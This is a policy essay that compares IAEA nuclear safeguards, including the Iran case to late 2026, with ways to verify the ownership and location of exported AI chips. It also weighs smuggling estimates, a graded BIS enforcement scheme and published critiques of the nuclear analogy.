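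The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) sets three aims for safeguards in states with comprehensive agreements: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Several governments had questioned the approach, and the agency replied that the approach gave inspectors no new rights. The agency promised "credible assurance" because absolute assurance is impossible.

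The protocol gives the IAEA better means of checking, though it does not widen what a comprehensive agreement covers. Only a state with a protocol can therefore receive the broader conclusion, that all its nuclear material, not just what it declared, remained in peaceful activities. According to the IAEA, protocols were in force in 144 states by June 2025. Morocco first received the broader conclusion in the IAEA's statement for 2024. Even that conclusion means only that a thorough search found no sign of undeclared material, as in South Africa in 1992.

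### Production records as a second account

On-chip attestation, like the routine inspections at Tuwaitha, checks only what someone has declared. To find the cloud company's other 2,000 chips, a verifier needs someone other than the company to report how many exist.

The manufacturers are the best source because there are so few of them. Most leading AI chips begin as silicon wafers at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Only three companies make most of that memory. The research group Epoch AI already estimates each leading chip designer's use of wafers, packaging and memory.

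With the manufacturers' own records, the calculation would be

chips without a declared holder = chips that passed final testing − chips destroyed − chips declared by all holders.

Suppose a manufacturer has passed 1,000,000 chips, recyclers have shredded 20,000, and holders around the world declare 968,000. The other 12,000 have no declared holder, and they would include the 2,000 that the cloud company never mentioned. Each chip has a serial number, so an investigator could look up an undeclared chip's first buyer and start there.

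A manufacturer might under-report its output, but a verifier could check the reported figure against the components used. If 10,000 wafers carry 60 chips each and the yield is 70 per cent, the factory should get 420,000 working chips. But an outsider who knew the yield only to within two percentage points could be wrong by 12,000 chips. Memory deliveries would also limit how many chips the factory could have made, because each chip of a given model needs a fixed number of memory stacks. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that memory, chip size, packaging and yield all vary between designs, so a verifier would have to do a separate calculation for each model.

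The calculation works only if nearly everyone declares. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If American owners were exempt, a smuggler could buy chips in Texas and fly them abroad, and nobody could tell them apart from millions of lawful undeclared chips. Concentrated ownership would make a full account easier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so five declarations would cover most of it. The remainder would still equal the computing power of almost 6 million Nvidia H100 chips.

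Public estimates are too rough to serve as the second account. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its world total by the equivalent of about 1 million H100s, or 5 per cent, which is more than its central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China. The companies have not published exact sales for most chip types, as Epoch AI notes, so a verifier would need confidential access to their records.

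Production records can also show the right number of chips but the wrong customer. According to CNAS, TSMC was under investigation by mid-2025 for its part in making chips for Huawei, a Chinese company whose access to such technology the United States restricts. A verifier would therefore have to investigate who was behind large orders as well as how many chips were made.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's checks of its sites found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. The missing 50,000 might have been in storage, in transit or in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which cites the figures, allows that none of them may have reached China. Comparing the two figures could not establish where the GPUs were, but it revealed a gap that inspecting the 86,000 more carefully would have missed.

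A verifier could also compare each large buyer's purchases with its floor space and electricity supply. Inspectors made a similar comparison when they judged that Tarmiya had too much power for a transformer factory. US prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. According to the indictment, that company had nowhere to store or use so many.

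### Estimates of smuggled chips

Nobody has a complete account of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from the cases that have come to light. CNAS estimated a median of 140,000 for 2024 by repeatedly drawing plausible values for quantities such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered those figures unreliable. CNAS (2023) had expected smugglers to move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year.

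Epoch AI estimated the total through 2025 in two ways. It measured computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one.

| | Chips leaving lawful supply chains | Chips on sale in China |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Indictments and press investigations alleging almost 300,000 H100-equivalents | Reported numbers of sellers and sizes of orders |
| Main adjustment | Adds undetected cases; subtracts false claims and chips that never arrived | Adds chips that buyers import without a dealer |
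| Median | 530,000 | 700,000 |
| 90 per cent range | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 230,000 to 2.3 million |

Combining the two gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's computing power, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 520,000 if those cases were a quarter of all smuggling, 1.3 million if they were a tenth, and about 160,000 if they were four fifths. Epoch AI used a median detection rate of 25 per cent, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

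The agreement between the two methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the same smugglers appear in both sets of cases and Epoch AI took some of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS. Still, even the low end of the range is about 90 times the 3,200 H100s that could reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold in 90 days. The estimates are good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they cannot show whether a new rule has cut it by a third.

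### Routes through universities and neighbouring countries

C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, looked for particular chips instead of a total. It described three routes in September 2026 (C4ADS, 2026).

Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of large orders for many products. In one example from C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a state research institute bought four Nvidia A100s for a communications platform from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

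On the second route, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The third was a way of hiding who was involved. C4ADS examined Megaspeed's ownership and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. That finding doesn't show that Megaspeed diverted chips, but a location check would not have revealed those owners.

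The first two routes together account for about $15 million, a tiny part of the trade that Epoch AI describes. C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly, and it believes its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Its work is more useful for showing investigators where to look than for estimating the size of the trade.

National trade statistics can reveal larger flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Comparing the two figures is the same test as matching a uranium shipper's report with the receiver's. Smugglers would have much more reason to hide the shipments in Malaysia than in China, where selling the chips is legal. Countries also differ in how they value goods and record goods in transit, and not every server contains AI chips,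 so Epoch AI says only that the $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling.

### The traces a chip leaves

Chips leave behind nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors collect with swabs. C4ADS and CNAS found their evidence in tenders, customs entries and advertisements, which people chose to publish and could stop publishing at any time.

Electricity use is the nearest thing to a physical trace that a chip leaves, but it lasts only while the chip is running. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 3,200 chips need around 4 megawatts before cooling. Many factories use that much, and a smuggler could divide the load among dozens of buildings. A site with 100,000 chips would need well over 100 megawatts, which takes a substation and large cooling equipment that satellites can see. Neither imagery nor power data can show whether the chips inside are smuggled, lawfully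 imported or made in China.

People who took part in the smuggling can answer that question. CNAS proposed paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does when a tip leads to a penalty. SEC informants receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. The SEC has paid them more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of at least $7 billion. An employee can know about a second warehouse or a false customer that appears in no record. Rewards also attract mistaken and malicious tips, so BIS would need enough investigators to check them.

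### Older, unenrolled and Chinese-made chips

A register begun today would have a large gap, because Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence offers no attestation on chips older than Blackwell. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that nearly all the chips smuggled in 2024, and about half of those smuggled in 2025, predated Blackwell. On those figures, roughly two thirds of the smuggled chips could not sign a reply even with their owners' cooperation.

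Sellers' records could help fill the gap, as South Africa's operating records did, but under the five-year rule exporters may begin in October 2027 to discard records of sales made after the first controls. BIS could ask them to keep the records longer, at little cost. It could also offer owners a period to enrol older chips without a penalty for late reporting. Honest owners would probably come forward, leaving fewer serial numbers to trace.

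No American register would include chips made in China. This would not affect a verifier looking only for diverted American chips, but it would seriously hamper one trying to work out how much computing power China has, because Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated performance, according to Epoch AI. Iraq's fertiliser works posed the same problem, since no foreign supplier had a record of the uranium extracted there. A complete account of China's chips would need production records from both TSMC and SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes processors for Huawei, and BIS cannot obtain SMIC's records without China's consent.

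## From a discrepancy to a finding

When a gap in the accounts, a broken seal or an unexpected particle turns up, somebody has to decide how serious it is. At the IAEA, that decision passes from the inspectors to the rest of the permanent staff (the secretariat), then to the director general and finally to the Board of Governors. Most gaps never reach the Board. For example, if a clerk has typed 1,050 kg for a cylinder that holds 1,500 kg, an inspector checks the cylinder and the state corrects its report, which settles the matter.

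### The steps and who takes them

| Step | What it means | Who takes it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | Two records disagree, or a record disagrees with what an inspector sees | Inspector | The mismatch itself |
| Anomaly | Something that might result from diversion, or that keeps the IAEA from ruling it out | Inspectors and secretariat | For example, a gap of a significant quantity or a refused visit |
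| Unresolved question | The state has answered, but its answer does not fit the evidence | Secretariat, then the director general in a report to the Board | A reason why the answer fails |
| Inability to verify | The IAEA cannot tell whether material stayed in peaceful use | Director general reports it; the Board can make it a formal finding | A necessary check that the IAEA could not complete |
| Non-compliance | A serious breach of the safeguards agreement | Board of Governors | Facts that establish the breach |
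| Enforcement | Sanctions or other measures | UN Security Council and individual governments | Whatever persuades them to act |

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it must call on the state to remedy the breach and must report it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Under paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, the Board *may* make the same report if it finds that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. A case can skip steps, and the Board can make both findings on the same day.

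Carlson (2022) explains that negotiators wrote paragraph 19 of the standard agreement so that the Board could act without a definitive finding of non-compliance. Neither "diversion" nor "non-compliance" has an agreed definition, which Carlson finds surprising given their possible consequences. Inspectors are unlikely to find a finished bomb, so the agreement also refers to diversion "for purposes unknown", and inspectors do not have to prove what a state did with missing material. Carlson thinks the Board should apply the usual standard in international fact-finding, the balance of probabilities. Not knowing where material went would not meet that standard by itself, and the Board would have to investigate any reasonable explanation before rejecting it.

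By Carlson's count, the IAEA had reported six states for non-compliance by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

### How the IAEA treats missing evidence

When the IAEA can no longer monitor material, it reports that it cannot verify the material's status. It does not conclude that the state diverted the material or that the material is still where it was.

Inspectors who treated missing evidence as guilt would condemn honest states for a failed camera or a flooded road, and an enemy could incriminate a state by cutting a cable. But if missing evidence counted as innocence, the easiest way for a state to pass an inspection would be to prevent it. The rule against doing either also protects the credibility of the agency's favourable conclusions, because other governments know that the agency reaches them only for states it could check.

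Critics can reply that "cannot verify" describes both an accident and a deliberate refusal of access. A state that refuses access can keep that status for years while its material stays just as dangerous. Other governments will also make their own guesses about what could not be verified, and some may act on the worst one.

Part of the answer is to treat a state's duty to provide evidence separately from what that evidence would show. Refusing a visit does not prove that anyone moved the uranium, but if the agreement entitles inspectors to that visit, the refusal is a breach wherever the uranium is. The Board can then act on the refusal, which it can establish. This does not resolve the hardest cases, now including Iran, where a state has a real reason to keep inspectors out and may also have something to hide.

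### Uranium particles in Iran

In 2019 the IAEA began asking Iran about possible nuclear work at four places Iran had never declared. The table compares the agency's assessments, from the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), with the answers Iran's mission to the IAEA (2025) gave in a note that June.

| Site | The IAEA's assessment | Iran's answer |
|---|---|---|
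| Lavisan-Shian | Workers drilled a disc of natural uranium metal into flakes and treated them chemically | The IAEA closed the matter in 2004 and has shown no proof |
| Varamin | A pilot plant milled and converted uranium from 1999 to 2003 | The site produced sodium sulphate |
| Turquzabad | A store for nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both | Ordinary warehouses and scrap |
| Marivan | Explosive tests in preparation for using neutron detectors | A former mine where workers defused old munitions |

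Inspectors took samples at the last three sites in 2019 and 2020 and found particles of processed uranium. They did not go back to Lavisan-Shian, because bulldozers had levelled it in 2003 and 2004. At Turquzabad, the particles included low-enriched uranium with traces of uranium-236, an isotope that forms when uranium is in a reactor. The work the IAEA believed Iran had done at Varamin could not explain these particles. Satellite images showed people scraping the ground at Turquzabad from November 2018, about three months before inspectors sampled the site.

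Iran said in 2023 that it had exhausted its efforts to find where the particles came from. In a June 2025 note, it blamed sabotage and complained that the IAEA had relied on fabricated documents from Israel. Iran has reason to object to evidence from a declared enemy, but the IAEA's own inspectors collected the particles. Sabotage is possible in principle, since a few grams of dust would be enough to contaminate a site, but it would not explain why containers left Turquzabad in 2018, as the IAEA believes they did. Iran says that workers dismantled all the containers on the spot. It promised information on where the pieces went but had provided none by February 2025.

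The IAEA stopped pursuing two of the four cases. In January 2022 it declared the Lavisan-Shian issue "no longer outstanding" because further questions were unlikely to achieve anything. It did the same for Marivan in 2023, after Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles there. In both cases the agency still held that the work had been nuclear-related and undeclared. Iran nevertheless attributes the closures to its cooperation and accuses the agency of reopening settled matters.

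An ordinary accounting discrepancy also led to an unresolved question. In 2022 an Iranian plant dissolved waste and metal from old experiments at a Tehran laboratory. Iran declared that the material contained 302.7 kg of natural uranium, but inspectors measured a different amount. Iran corrected its reports in February 2024, which balanced the plant's accounts. But the correction meant that the waste had contained less uranium than Iran had declared two decades earlier, which left a gap in the laboratory's accounts. The IAEA concluded that measurement error could not explain the gap. Iran rejected the calculation and asked to reopen the plant's accounts.

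Iran also argued that the laboratory's material had been under IAEA seal since 2003. The seal is good evidence that no one removed uranium after that date, but it doesn't cover the period of the experiments, which took place between 1995 and 2000. Even the whole 302.7 kg is only 3 per cent of a significant quantity of natural uranium. The gap mattered because it came from secret work on uranium metal, and the missing material might still be outside safeguards.

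### Reduced monitoring from 2021

In a 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran accepted much more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. Inspectors could ask for daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and they continuously monitored stored centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal and stopped applying the additional protocol, which it had signed but never ratified. In June 2022, it had the deal's cameras and other monitoring equipment removed. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production as a result.

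Iran says the deal entitled it to respond in this way to other parties' failures. That argument applies to the extra monitoring, but Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, the part of its safeguards arrangements that requires early notice of new nuclear facilities. It went back to an older version that let it wait to give notice until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA says a state cannot make that change alone.

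Inspectors continued to visit the declared enrichment plants, though in September 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced inspectors. The safeguards agreement lets a state reject individual inspectors. The agency acknowledged this but complained that Iran had used the right in a way that seriously affected the agency's work.

### The Board's finding of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board adopted a resolution, which the IAEA published the same day. The Board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over the undeclared sites amounted to non-compliance. It found separately, under the equivalent of paragraph 19, that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

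Neither finding was that Iran was building a bomb. The Board based the first on what it could document, including unanswered questions, cleaned-up sites and explanations that its experts did not find credible. Iran's mission had already argued that the absence of any evidence of diversion confirmed that its programme was peaceful. That argument is weak, because the agency's complaint is that Iran withheld the evidence. The mission also said that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60 per cent, which is correct, since the treaty sets no limit on enrichment.

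The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. The resolution's sponsors explain in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that they wanted to give Iran time to change course.

### The strikes and the loss of access

Israel attacked Iran the next day. Israeli strikes, and US strikes on three nuclear sites on 22 June, badly damaged or destroyed the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

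In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. Iran formally ended that agreement on 20 November, after the Board passed another resolution. Its foreign minister blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation, but the Arms Control Association notes that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement before the vote. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

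The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report from June, gives the agency's last figures for Iran's enriched uranium. It estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. Operating records supplied the other 8 kg. The total contains up to

440.9 × 0.6 = 265 kg of uranium-235,

or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to check such material every month. By mid-November 2026 it had not seen this stock for 17 months.

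### Iran's account

Iran says the attacks ended verification and that threats of further attacks prevent it from resuming. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, accused the United States of turning the consequences of its own illegal attack into a case against Iran, according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that by November Iran was refusing even to discuss resuming inspections while the US president was threatening its nuclear sites. Iran said it remained committed to resuming safeguards once conditions allowed.

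Iran also worries about where inspection data would go. Iran Daily, a state-owned newspaper, printed the argument that safeguards agreements made no specific provision for war, and that information given to inspectors would reach the Board and, through it, the enemy. The United States sits on the Board and recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. A report of where the uranium is could well be used to choose targets.

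The first part of Iran's account is correct. Inspectors were working in the country until the 2025 strikes, and the IAEA has condemned attacks on nuclear facilities. The account explains less well why Iran has kept inspectors away from sites that were not bombed. The June 2026 report lists 13 declared facilities that the strikes did not affect, but inspectors reached only the three units at the Bushehr power plant during the period it covers. The agency also maintains that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and it has proposed that inspectors return gradually.

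### The position in November 2026

In June 2026 the Board noted that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material Iran had previously declared. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, considers concrete action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any measure.

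The agency's November report singled out the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's finding. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is, whether it is operating or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that much of the highly enriched uranium is probably there too.

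In February 2026 the agency offered to start by examining the plant's design documents, at the Iranian atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran if Iran preferred, which would not have required anyone to enter the tunnels. Iran had still not allowed this by November. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at that month's Board meeting.

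The declaration of the Isfahan plant gives the IAEA a named facility to ask about and creates a duty to let inspectors in. But it provides almost no assurance about enrichment in Iran, because inspectors cannot compare it with a building, a machine or any uranium. The agency therefore cannot tell whether the declaration is accurate or badly misleading.

Iran also shows that good measurements can establish a breach without ending it. Wasil (2024) argues in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that enforcement often depends on what powerful states want. Brundage notes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions about Iran, but "bombs are still falling". Governments did disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors can't measure. Brundage expects a similar "last mile" problem with AI, where a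 verifier might count the chips in the largest data centres but miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature.

Another difficulty for the IAEA is that its evidence depends on access that the accused state controls. Iran removed IAEA cameras in the same month that the Board passed a critical resolution in 2022, and it ended the Cairo agreement on the day the Board passed another in 2025. A verifier of AI chips would do better with penalties that the chips' owner cannot respond to by cutting off access to evidence.

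### A graded response for chips

Suppose BIS monitors 1,000 companies, of which 20 are smuggling. In one month, 5 per cent of the honest companies and 80 per cent of the smugglers have chips that fail to reply.

| | Honest companies | Smugglers | Smugglers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips fail to reply | 49 | 16 | 25 per cent |
| Still no good explanation after two weeks | 2 | 14 | 88 per cent |

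If BIS punished every missing reply, it would penalize three honest companies for every smuggler. The second row assumes that nearly all honest companies can reconnect their chips or show where they are within two weeks, while most smugglers cannot. Failing to do either in that time is therefore much stronger evidence of smuggling than the original missing reply. Two of the 16 remaining companies are still honest, so BIS should visit before it imposes a penalty.

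The deadlines below are illustrative, since no regulator has published a schedule like this.

| Step | When BIS takes it | The owner's deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A chip misses a reply | 3 days to reconnect it or explain | Software sends the query |
| Document check | The owner does not answer, or gives an explanation that needs proof | 10 days to send repair orders or transfer reports | BIS analyst |
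| Visit | The documents are missing or contradictory | 2 days to admit an inspector | BIS field officer, with the host government's consent |
| Hold on new sales | The owner refuses the visit, or the inspector cannot find the chips | 30 days to contest the hold | Senior BIS official |
| Penalty | Evidence shows a violation | Time to prepare a defence | Administrative judge or criminal court |

BIS would put a hold on new sales after about 15 days. That is reasonably quick for 3,200 missing H100s, which would need 90 days to train a model that reaches the EU's systemic-risk threshold. But 32,000 could do it in nine days, so BIS should skip the document check when many chips stop reporting at the same time.

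A refused visit should be enough to justify the hold, as long as the owner agreed to visits when it bought the chips. BIS could then stop shipments to a company that refuses visits without having to prove smuggling. If the host government blocked the visit, the company might not be at fault, but BIS would have no better grounds for allowing it more chips.

BIS should also record why it closes a case. "The owner produced the chips" and "we could not find out" have very different implications, and the IAEA's phrase "no longer outstanding" did not distinguish a possible explanation from a lack of further leads. BIS should recheck every account that a correction affects, because the missing chips may have moved from one company's books to another's.

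The official who decides on a hold should not be the analyst who raised the query, though both would still work for a government with its own interest in the outcome.

### What US export enforcement adds

Unlike the IAEA, BIS can refuse or revoke a licence and fine a company up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei. The Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations, which carry up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to sell that company controlled American goods, and often don't get one.

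BIS already has its own version of "cannot verify", the Unverified List. It can list a foreign buyer when its officers cannot confirm that the buyer is genuine. Listing makes further purchases harder without accusing the buyer of a crime. Under a policy announced in October 2022, BIS can list a company 60 days after requesting a check if the host government prevents the check. After another 60 days of obstruction, it can move the company to the Entity List. These deadlines are slow for AI chips, but they put a time limit on the kind of stalemate that Iran has maintained since 2025.

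Refusing further sales is probably the most useful of these powers. The IAEA supplies nothing that Iran badly needs. A cloud company in Johor, however, will want the next generation of Nvidia chips, as well as repairs and software updates for the ones it has, so it has a strong reason to let an inspector in.

A shell company set up to buy one shipment has no such reason. Fines also work poorly against it. If a smuggler makes a 50 per cent profit on a shipment and the fine is twice the shipment's value, smuggling loses money on average only if the chance of paying the fine exceeds one in four. Investigators may detect a quarter of smuggling, as Epoch AI assumed, but they will collect fines much less often from companies that have already closed.

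US export law still applies to a controlled chip after it goes abroad, and it covers many chips made in Taiwan because their makers use American technology. But American officials need the Malaysian government's consent to inspect a data centre in Malaysia, and its help to arrest anyone there. In China, they would have to ask a government that wants the chips to stay. The United States can punish a company in Johor that sends servers to Shenzhen if the company has American business, assets or staff to lose, but it has no practical way to get the servers back.

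## Objections to using safeguards as a model for chips

American export law gives BIS stronger penalties than the IAEA has, but penalties are useful only if declarations and checks can identify violators. Three studies have examined whether nuclear verification methods would work for AI.

### Studies that attempt the transfer

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) listed 24 tools that IAEA analysts use to evaluate a state and looked for an AI version of each. Krawec judged each version by how technically difficult it was, whether it needed several governments to cooperate, who would be willing and able to introduce it, and how soon they could. Krawec discussed three of the tools in detail.

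| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database of news, research papers and company announcements | A public database on AI models and hardware | High: researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports that go beyond a state's legal duties | Developers publish more about incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium: it depends on companies' goodwill |
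| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a facility | A hardware inventory report for each data centre | Low: no organisation can compel companies to file one |

The hardware inventory report is the closest of these to an ownership record, though it would also list memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec considers the idea sound and rates it low only because it needs a central body with power over AI companies. That is a fair judgement of a worldwide scheme, but BIS can already attach conditions to licences for exported American chips, so it would not have to wait for a new organisation.

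*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares how governments have verified non-proliferation treaties, American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. The strongest verification system of each type had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors missed serious violations, as in Iraq. This record is encouraging but limited, because few governments are known to have tried to cheat under the strongest systems. Baker describes the additional protocol as nearly untested against secret weapons work.

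Baker then used these methods to design a system for AI chips. States would report every advanced chip and every machine that makes them, and would keep data-centre chips at declared sites except when moving them. At chip factories, instruments on the machines would measure output and monitors at the gates would check for unreported shipments. At data centres, inspectors would choose chip identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. An operator could try to explain missing chips by claiming that they had left the day before, so each site would have to hold a chip for a minimum period before shipping it on.

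By Baker's count, the design gives at least five separate chances to detect a large stock of chips at undeclared sites and three to detect tampering at declared ones. Baker offers the design as evidence that such a system is possible, and does not recommend it as policy. Baker concludes that verification would be about as hard as problems nuclear negotiators have solved, but only if engineers first develop secure, private and affordable ways to inspect chips, and governments start with a limited system that they can expand.

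Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, went further and asked how states could verify what chips were doing. They adapted a framework from the IAEA, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. In their scheme, organisations declare both the large groups of chips they own and how they use them. The verifier then has four things to establish:

- The declared work happened as declared.
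- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
- Nobody has a large undeclared group of chips.

A cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If the verifier has a 90 per cent chance of catching a false statement about declared chips but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the cheat will build the data centre, and the scheme will have about a 20 per cent chance of catching it. Spending more on attestation would not raise that chance.

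Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle cover all four tasks. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their value depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are.

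All three are desk studies, so they can show that a method has no obvious flaw, but not that it would work against a determined smuggler.

### Criticism of a world agency for AI

Much of the published criticism is about a broader proposal than ownership records for chips. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that advanced AI might need an international regulator like the IAEA, and several nuclear policy specialists objected.

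In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Stewart (2023) argues that states act together against a global threat only after they agree on what it is and that it is credible. Everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, but Stewart wrote that no one had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world.

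In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) also argued that fear of catastrophe was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. They would prefer product approval like that of the US Food and Drug Administration and an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. Foreign Policy (2023) called it "likely a pipe dream" to build an institution like the IAEA for AI in time to match AI's progress. Chatham House (2026) concluded that the political economy of AI made international coordination close to impossible, and advised states and companies to prepare to push for it after a crisis.

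These are good reasons not to expect a treaty soon, but they are much weaker objections to requiring the owner of an exported server to report its location. The United States already applies export controls to the server, and the buyer and BIS can agree that a server licensed for Johor should be there without agreeing on whether AI threatens human survival. Such a rule would not need a treaty, but the scheme would be much smaller, covering only goods subject to American law.

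Wasil thinks AI agreements will need international verification, but has doubts about enforcement based on past cases involving chemical weapons as well as Iran. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects for banned chemical arms, suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 after finding a violation. Russia supported Syria, and the Security Council took no stronger measures. This concern is about who acts after a violation is found, so it applies more to chips in China, where BIS can't act, than to a company that still wants to buy from Nvidia.

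In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but they argue that chips do not, because smugglers already move them in bulk, Chinese firms can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

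This description combines two activities that the nuclear system separates. Supplier governments decide who may buy sensitive goods, while the IAEA checks what happens to the material afterwards. Smuggling shows that chip controls can be evaded, but smugglers have not faced a general register of owners or routine location checks, so their success is weak evidence that such checks would fail. The argument about substitutes is much stronger, because if Chinese chips become good enough, even a perfect record of American ones will matter less each year. Horowitz and Kahn think export controls gain time, and verification could at best extend it.

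Hatz (2025) offers a more general defence of the comparison in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works. Hatz finds that researchers often use nuclear history to describe a problem precisely, identify what will not work, or widen the range of policies people will consider. None of these uses requires AI to resemble uranium closely, so they justify studying safeguards. Copying a particular safeguard requires a closer resemblance, and each of the remaining objections concerns a point where that resemblance may fail.

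### Consent and the treaty bargain

States accepted comprehensive safeguards as part of an exchange under the NPT. Those without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, other parties promised to cooperate on peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Each state also gained some assurance that its neighbours were not building nuclear weapons.

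A cloud company in Johor has no say in American export rules and no assurance that they will last. The US government currently allows Nvidia's H200 chips into China case by case, while a bill that may be added to this year's defence act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips there for at least 18 months, as Faisal reports. Under the NPT, the state that admits inspectors is the one that might build a bomb. The company in Johor would instead accept checks mainly because of what someone in another country might do, and China, the country that most concerns BIS, would declare nothing.

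The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Hatz cites a study concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop the spread of weapons. Rivals would probably see a chip register designed to preserve an American lead in much the same way as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

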